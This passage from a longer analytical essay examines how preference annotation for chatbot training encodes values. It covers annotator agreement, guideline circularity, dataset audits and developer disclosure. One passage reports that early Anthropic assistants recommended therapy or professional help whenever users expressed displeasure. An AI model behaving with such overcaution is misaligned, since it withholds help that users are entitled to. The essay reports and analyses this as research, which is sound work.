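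Riezler worries that computational linguists do something similar. Experts may use a particular test to label sentences, then build the same test into a program that predicts the labels. The program will be very accurate, but this shows only that the experts applied their knowledge consistently.

Preference projects can be circular in a similar way. Suppose the guidelines say that a helpful reply ends with an offer of further help. Annotators reward such endings, the reward model learns to do the same, and evaluators using the same guidelines judge the trained chatbot more helpful. Agreement is high throughout, but nobody has checked whether users got the help they needed. The parallel with Riezler isn't exact, because nobody writes the rule into the reward model by hand. When a reward model predicts new labels well, the labels must follow some pattern in the text, but that pattern may not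 be helpfulness.

Riezler proposes three ways to break the circle:

- employ people without expert knowledge, who have to rely on plain written instructions
- judge the labels by their usefulness for some outside task
- use data that people have produced for their own purposes, such as translations or product reviews

Testing systems on an outside task can change how they rank. When researchers ranked programs that analyse sentence structure by how much they improved a biomedical search system, the order differed from the one in the standard test.

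Non-experts are less helpful when the question is about values. Riezler says that circularity vanishes with naive coders, because researchers can't pass their theoretical terms on to them directly. But the padlock rules contain no such terms. Non-experts could learn either rule from a single sentence and would still reach an agreement of 0.81. They can reveal that experts have been relying on something unwritten, but their own agreement may still come from a rule stated in the guidelines.

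Riezler quotes a warning from Artstein and Poesio that experts who are long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, not because they follow the written instructions. So when a developer's own researchers agree closely, the guidelines may not be the reason.

### When obedience is what the developer wants

None of this matters much to a developer that only wants annotators to apply its policy, as in Coyne's extension role. A company that has decided to refuse padlock requests should be pleased with the refusing team, whatever its members privately think. For some qualities, there may be nothing to capture beyond the rule. If a company decides that its chatbot will use British spelling, annotators who follow that guideline are right.

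Agreement still isn't sufficient, because the refusing team would have reached 0.81 just as easily if the vendor had sent it the wrong guidelines. To rule that out, the designers have to label a sample of pairs themselves and compare their labels with the team's.

Designers should do this without consulting their own guidelines, since a written rule can misstate what they want. A designer might write that annotators should prefer refusal whenever someone asks how to open a lock without a key. She might then see a request from a parent whose toddler is stuck in the bathroom, and prefer the explanation. Annotators who chose the refusal followed her rule, but their labels are wrong by her own values. So even in the extension role, annotators can obey the guidelines without capturing the designers' values.

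When annotators judge facts, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their answers in different ways, because ten people who all skip the same check will make the same mistake. If a public split 60/40 on padlocks produced labels with a kappa of 0.81, the developer should suspect that something in the protocol had replaced the public's opinions.

### Why close agreement between models proves little

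Dsouza and Kovatchev had language models label the same replies as their human annotators. Pre-trained models tended to agree with one another more than people did. The models' choices of the better reply correlated moderately with people's choices, but they agreed poorly with people on how much better it was. High agreement therefore does not by itself show that labels capture people's values. Dsouza and Kovatchev take the models' high agreement as a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity.

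If a single model labels the same data twice with its randomness switched off, it should give the same labels both times, for a kappa of 1, but the second run adds no information. Although different models aren't copies of each other, their labels still aren't independent, because developers train the models on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's output.

Models may agree with each other partly because they don't get tired or click the wrong button. A developer can test this. Suppose people split 80/20 on every pair, so that two random people agree 68 percent of the time. An annotator who always picked the majority's choice would match a random person 80 percent of the time. So if models agree closely because they judge as people do but with less noise, they should match people more often than people match each other. If they agree with each other on 95 percent of pairs but match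 people on only 65 percent, they have something in common that people lack. The moderate correlation that Dsouza and Kovatchev report doesn't show which is the case, and current models may behave differently from those in their January 2025 paper.

Models make the protocol effect easy to measure, since a developer can give the same model two versions of the guidelines. The result describes how that model interprets the guidelines, and people may interpret them differently. It may also depend on trivial details. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to a prompt led to dramatically different annotations. It also cites evidence that people who label alongside a model adopt its labels even where they would otherwise have chosen differently. Agreement between a person and a model is therefore weak evidence of shared values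 if the person saw the model's answer first.

### Checks that could separate obedience from shared values

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed projects tried to reach high agreement. Several of them knew high agreement didn't make the labels correct, but felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data. Harvey and colleagues recommend gathering separate evidence of validity, and note that agreement may not be meaningful when the task is to state a preference.

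Five checks are relevant to preference data, and one of them can't separate obedience from shared values at all.

| Check | Expected result if annotators share the value | Expected result if they only follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups write guidelines for the same value without contact | Annotators agree nearly as well across the two sets as within them | Agreement across the sets falls on contested pairs |
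| People without guidelines or training judge the same pairs | They mostly choose the same replies as trained annotators | They split as the public does |
| Annotators judge some pairs twice | They mostly repeat their choices | They mostly repeat their choices |
| Interviewers ask what the key terms mean | Annotators give similar answers, even about cases the guidelines omit | Annotators recite the rule and diverge where it runs out |
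| Researchers predict annotators' judgements outside the task | The labels predict them | The labels predict little |

Independently written guidelines would allow a developer to estimate *I* and *P*. This need not be expensive, because with 400 contested pairs the standard error on an agreement rate of 65 percent is about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish it easily from 80 percent. It is harder to ensure that both groups of writers have the same value in mind. If one group takes "harmless" to mean that nobody gets hurt and the other takes it to mean that nobody gets offended, agreement will fall even if everybody's values are the same. Harvey and colleagues found that missing definitions make existing datasets very hard to compare. One review of text collections annotated for negation found that a third of the collections had no guidelines.

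Collective Constitutional AI came close to running this check on preference data, using one set of principles from Anthropic and another from the public. But the published comparison was between the finished chatbots, so it doesn't show how often the two sets of principles led to the same label.

OpenAI has also partly tested the use of untrained comparison groups. Contractors who hadn't taken its entry test liked InstructGPT's replies about as much as those who had, but the untested contractors may still have received the instructions. OpenAI's public consultation came closer to a true untrained comparison, because it compared participants' own rankings with a model's application of the Model Spec. Neither comparison can show that the untrained group was right, since people without guidelines may misunderstand the task. A developer should therefore read the pairs on which trained and untrained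 people differ, as well as count them.

**Repeating items** is the check with the clearest record on preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets, and Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same items in two formats. The check is rare elsewhere. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, of which 56 reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever done it. Repetition also can't distinguish a conviction from a well-learned rule, since members of both padlock teams would repeat 90.5 percent of their choices.

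Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews for finding out how annotators read a word. The criteria that participants wrote or rated for OpenAI's CoVal data are a rough equivalent. An interviewer should concentrate on cases that the guidelines don't cover, such as the toddler in the bathroom, because on other cases annotators can all recite the rule they learned and sound as if they share a value. Researchers can check the guidelines in a similar way. One of Harvey's interviewees had people who knew the underlying theory rate how clear each label's definition was and how well it fitted the theory.

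**Prediction outside the task**, or whether annotators' labels predict their choices elsewhere, comes closest to what most people mean by having a value. Ghafouri and colleagues list it among the marks of a genuine preference, along with stability and a sensible fit with the person's other attitudes. A developer might wait a month and then ask annotators in an anonymous survey whether they would want a relative to use a chatbot that explains how to open padlocks or one that declines. The refusing team's labels would predict the wrong answer for most of its members.

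The developer has to choose the outside judgement in advance, because it is easy to find some outcome that the labels predict. Harvey and colleagues describe a project in which people labelled faces for fine-grained emotions at particular moments. The staff judged the labels by whether a model trained on them could detect if someone was sad in general, which is a different question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a proper outside standard for their preference data, but only because they had set the rewards in their driving game themselves. Benchmarks for reward models are a weaker test, because their correct answers are often based on someone else's guidelines.

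A developer can also test whether the labels reveal who produced them, which they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of language-understanding datasets in which a model could predict which annotator had written a given example. For preference data, the developer could have two vendors label the same contested pairs, then train a classifier to predict the vendor from the labels. In the padlock example, one label identifies the team 95 percent of the time. If the classifier does much better than chance, the vendors' protocols or their annotators differ on those pairs, even if agreement within each team is high.

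## Reading the values back out of a finished dataset

Outsiders seldom see an annotation protocol at work. At best they get the finished dataset and have to infer the values it records from the prompts, replies and labels. Researchers have tried coding the conversations against a list of values, searching for written principles that reproduce the labels, and looking for features of the text that predict which reply annotators prefer.

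One item from Community Alignment shows how these audits differ. A user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. One reply suggested classics such as a black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt, while another put sustainability first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. The annotator preferred the first reply.

### Coding conversations with a list of values

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built the list of values in *Value Imprint* by searching nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and grouping what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then coded 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's public dataset. In one, a user announces a plan to rob a dentist and the assistant replies that this is a bad idea and a crime. The researchers coded this conversation as "duty and accountability". The outfit request would probably count as "information seeking",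 which covers information for immediate practical use, although a coder might put the reply about second-hand clothes under "well-being and peace", which includes sustainability.

Information seeking made up 37 percent of the coded conversations and "wisdom and knowledge" 31 percent, while "justice and human/animal rights" made up 3 percent. The team trained a classifier on these codes and ran it on Anthropic's full dataset and two others. They checked 500 of its results by hand and found that 84 percent were right. The classifier was least accurate on empathy and well-being, which had few training examples.

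The classifier found almost the same values in the replies annotators chose as in those they rejected. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84 percent of the chosen texts and 33.71 percent of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76 percent of both. If someone reversed every label, these figures would hardly change, but a model trained on the dataset would learn the opposite preferences. The audit therefore measures what the conversations are about rather than which trade-offs the labels favour.

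Part of the reason may be technical. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The two versions of a conversation in Anthropic's data differ only in the last reply, so in long conversations the classifier may never have reached the difference. For the other two datasets, the team coded only one answer to each prompt.

Counting topics is still useful, because a model can learn little about rights from a dataset with few conversations about them. Reading the items also turned up bad labels. For example, when a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the reply labeled as preferred proposed changing the definition of "woman".

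### Recovering principles from the labels

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards, looking for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce labels that already exist. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
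2. Software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to many pairs, choosing a reply or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The software discards principles that rarely apply or that predict the labels badly, and keeps the best few.

For the outfit pair, the model might generate "select the reply that answers the question directly" and "select the reply that doesn't lecture the user". Both fit this label, so we need other pairs to tell them apart, such as one in which a direct answer also contains a lecture.

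Recovered principles are hard to check because the language model used to test them already has preferences. On 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, a dataset for comparing chatbots, GPT-4o agreed with most human labels without any principles, which left little room for improvement. The researchers therefore repeated the test with all the labels reversed. In a small test set, GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed labels without principles and 66 percent with principles recovered from 65 other pairs. The method had evidently extracted preferences from the labels that the model didn't already have.

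The researchers also tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57 percent of choices in both datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58 percent of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41 percent in Arena, where voters more often chose the response it would reject.

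In another test, the recovered principles suggested that one regional group of PRISM participants ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high because they liked concise replies. This explanation rests on 30 pairs, with none held back for checking. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well, and that a principle can predict annotators' choices even if none of them used it.

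### Finding features that predict choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such data into a few recurring components, describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then writes a description of each feature based on pairs where that feature is strong. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

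In the outfit pair, the second-hand reply has the feature "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options". Across Community Alignment, that feature lowers a reply's win rate by 34 percentage points.

The annotators' strong tendency to reject replies that promote sustainability is weak evidence of their views on the environment. Three-quarters of them place themselves on the left or in the centre politically, and when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. A beginner who wanted to build a website, for instance, got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. The model that wrote the deliberately varied replies had apparently inserted some values where they didn't belong, so the protocol helped create the pattern. A reward model could still learn it and mark down sustainability when a user asks about home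 insulation, where it is relevant.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets and checked it in several ways:

- They kept only descriptions that predicted where a feature appeared in other pairs.
- The annotators' own written explanations matched at least one active feature 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.
- Three outside researchers judged all 47 of the most predictive features understandable and 41 of them helpful.
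- The features captured, on average, 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

The last figure varied widely between datasets. It was 93 percent for Arena but only 30 percent for Anthropic's dataset, so the audit misses most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's labels.

A value may also be absent from such a list because it is hard to detect in text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who rated the importance of qualities such as factuality before scoring any replies. Participants who prioritised a quality did not favour replies that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it, but they did favour replies from models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. An auditor with only the text measures might wrongly conclude that people ignore their stated priorities.

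### An audit is also an annotation project

Auditors have to write categories, choose coders and settle disagreements, so their results depend on a protocol too. The five coders for *Value Imprint* reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on 200 items, but only after several rounds of discussion and practice with a fixed list of values. Their agreement shows that they applied the list consistently, but the list has no category for values such as brevity or candour. A second team could test the list by drawing up its own and coding the same conversations with it.

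The other two methods use language models for most of the description, so the same problem arises in the choice of prompts and settings. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking each method's top ten features for each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which did not detect Arena voters' preference for headings and lists. However, Findeis and colleagues, who had tested 400 candidate principles, did find a preference for numbered lists in Arena data.

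Auditors who use different reward models can reach opposite conclusions about the same labels. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scores 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labelled by a language model. Two general-purpose reward models matched 73 and 75 percent of the labels, but a model that scores safety matched only 45 percent, slightly less than chance. The labels may favour helpfulness over safety, but if most of these pairs raise no safety question, many of the safety model's choices could be close to arbitrary.

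### What an audit can attribute to the protocol

In Anthropic's dataset, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests lost to refusals. In Arena, refusing was the least popular feature, lowering a reply's win rate by 31 points. The two datasets also contain different prompts and replies, so the difference may not be due to Anthropic's guidelines or the tastes of Arena's visitors.

The mix of prompts in a dataset could by itself reverse the values an audit finds. Suppose the same people, under the same guidelines, prefer refusal for 90 percent of questions about making weapons and 20 percent of questions about opening locks. If 80 percent of the prompts are about weapons and the rest are about locks, they prefer refusal 76 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If only 20 percent are about weapons, they prefer it 34 percent of the time. An auditor who reported only the overall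 refusal rate would find opposite values in the two datasets.

Movva and colleagues split the making of a dataset into three steps, which are drawing a prompt, drawing replies to it and drawing a label. The label also depends on the annotator and the guidelines, which gives

$$P(\text{item}) = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{replies} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, replies, annotator, guidelines})$$

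To isolate one influence, a researcher has to change it and keep the others fixed.

| Influence | What to change | Closest comparison so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The requests, with the same people and reply models | PRISM's free, values-based and controversial conversations |
| Replies | The candidate replies to the same prompts | Meta's simulated annotator choosing from ordinary or deliberately varied replies |
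| Annotators | Who judges the same pairs | MultiPref's experts and non-experts |
| Guidelines | The instructions, assigned to annotators at random | Röttger's three groups labelling the same posts |

Some evidence about a dataset's replies doesn't depend on labels. PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to start conversations about values, but PRISM's replies differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content. The researchers found this contrast by comparing the replies alone, so annotators' choices can't explain it. However, the participants and their exact prompts also differed, which may have contributed to the contrast.

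MultiPref makes it easier to compare annotators because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of the same 10,000 pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) measured how strongly each group's choices were associated with particular traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. For longer replies, the two sets of expert labels scored 0.30 and 0.32, both non-expert sets 0.37, and GPT-4-Turbo 0.38. If nearly every pair differs in length, these scores mean that annotators chose the longer reply about 65 to 69 percent of the time. Changing the annotators therefore changed the preference for length only a little. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the shared preference comes from the guidelines, because they didn't vary.

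These influences can also depend on one another. A rule about medical caution has no effect on a dataset without medical prompts, and little effect if every candidate reply is equally cautious. An experiment that estimates a rule's effect on one set of prompts may therefore give the wrong estimate for another.

### Whether a difference in the data reaches the model

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Movva and colleagues changed only the labels. They found Arena pairs in which one reply refused a request and the other typically gave unsafe content, and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the strongest examples. A reward model trained on the original data chose the right reply on 9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. A model trained after 1,000 reversals scored 46 percent, and its scores on mathematics, instruction following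 and other subjects barely changed. A small group of labels therefore largely determined how the reward model treated refusals. The experiment didn't include training a chatbot.

Anthropic saw a similar effect in finished chatbots in 2022, though without a controlled comparison. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and thought their data collection method made this likely. Each harmlessness conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request later in a conversation. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

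The difference between two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence. In April 2025, Meta released one version publicly while Chatbot Arena tested another. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' replies to the same prompts and found that the Arena version's were longer almost every time, with a score of 0.97 on their scale. They were also more enthusiastic and used more bold text. Arena's voters favour longer replies only modestly, with a score of 0.16. Training on such votes could make a model write longer replies almost every time, as the arithmetic for a low τ suggests, but the comparison doesn't show how Meta trained either version.

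In Collective Constitutional AI, a difference in principles carried through to the finished chatbots, but a model did the annotating. It is still uncertain how much of a difference between two sets of guidelines would carry through with human annotators.

### Preference training as a survey and as content moderation

Audits start from data, but most developers publish only descriptions of their work. For *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (FAccT 2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards to trace how the company's stated reasons and design choices had changed.

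Some researchers argue that RLHF combines surveying with content moderation. Developers select people, collect their judgements and aggregate them, and the result determines what a chatbot may say. The researchers focus on how developers select and instruct raters, since both steps build in a view of good behaviour before anyone compares two replies.

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current projects, judged as surveys, fall short of established standards, including defining the population whose views the data represent and showing that the questions measure what they are meant to measure. They also consider the projects as content moderation, and find that the rules are embedded so deeply in the model that outsiders can hardly examine them. They conclude that present disclosures don't let people with different values evaluate the finished systems properly.

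A developer could object that it never meant to run a survey, since annotators in Coyne's extension role need not represent any population. But the values are then the company's own rules, which makes the comparison with content moderation more apt and gives the public a stronger reason to ask what those rules are. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out some of its rules, but it doesn't show which instructions annotators received or how they applied them. Published documents are also limited evidence, since a developer may have done careful checks that it never described.

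### What an outsider would need

Someone judging a dataset would need a record of each step that could have changed the labels.

| What to publish | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates and worked examples | Whose judgement annotators gave, and under which rules |
| Where prompts came from and which ones the project removed | Which kinds of request the dataset covers |
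| The models, settings and instructions that produced the replies | Whether annotators could express a given preference |
| Recruitment, entry tests, pass marks, pay and labels per person | Whether screening removed dissent or a few people dominate |
| Pictures of the task screen, the order of items and the options for ties | Whether the form of the question influenced choices |
| Training materials, and gold items once they are out of use | Which answers annotators learned to give |
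| Individual labels under pseudonyms, including repeats and discarded pairs | Agreement before filtering, and the result of other voting rules |
| The weights and thresholds used to combine qualities | Trade-offs that no annotator decided |

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it had built its dataset or trained the model. Both concerns have some merit. Good preference data are expensive, and a rival could copy the methods behind them. A list of harmful prompts, or the exact threshold at which a model refuses, could help people get around its safeguards. Secrecy also protects quality checks, such as those that detect contractors' use of AI.

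Privacy is a further obstacle when the prompts are real conversations, as in Project Lily. Removing names may not hide the identity of a user who has described an illness, an employer and a home town in the same message. Annotators may also be identifiable from their age, country and political views combined.

These reasons apply to some rows of the table much more than to others. Publishing the level of agreement before filtering, the number of annotators, or the wording of the basic question would reveal no user's secrets and give attackers little help. For sensitive material, a developer could let outside auditors work with the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish their findings. It could also have new annotators label invented prompts under its real guidelines, then release all the labels. Outsiders could then examine how the guidelines work without seeing users' conversations,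 though they would have to trust that the developer had used the same guidelines for its training data.
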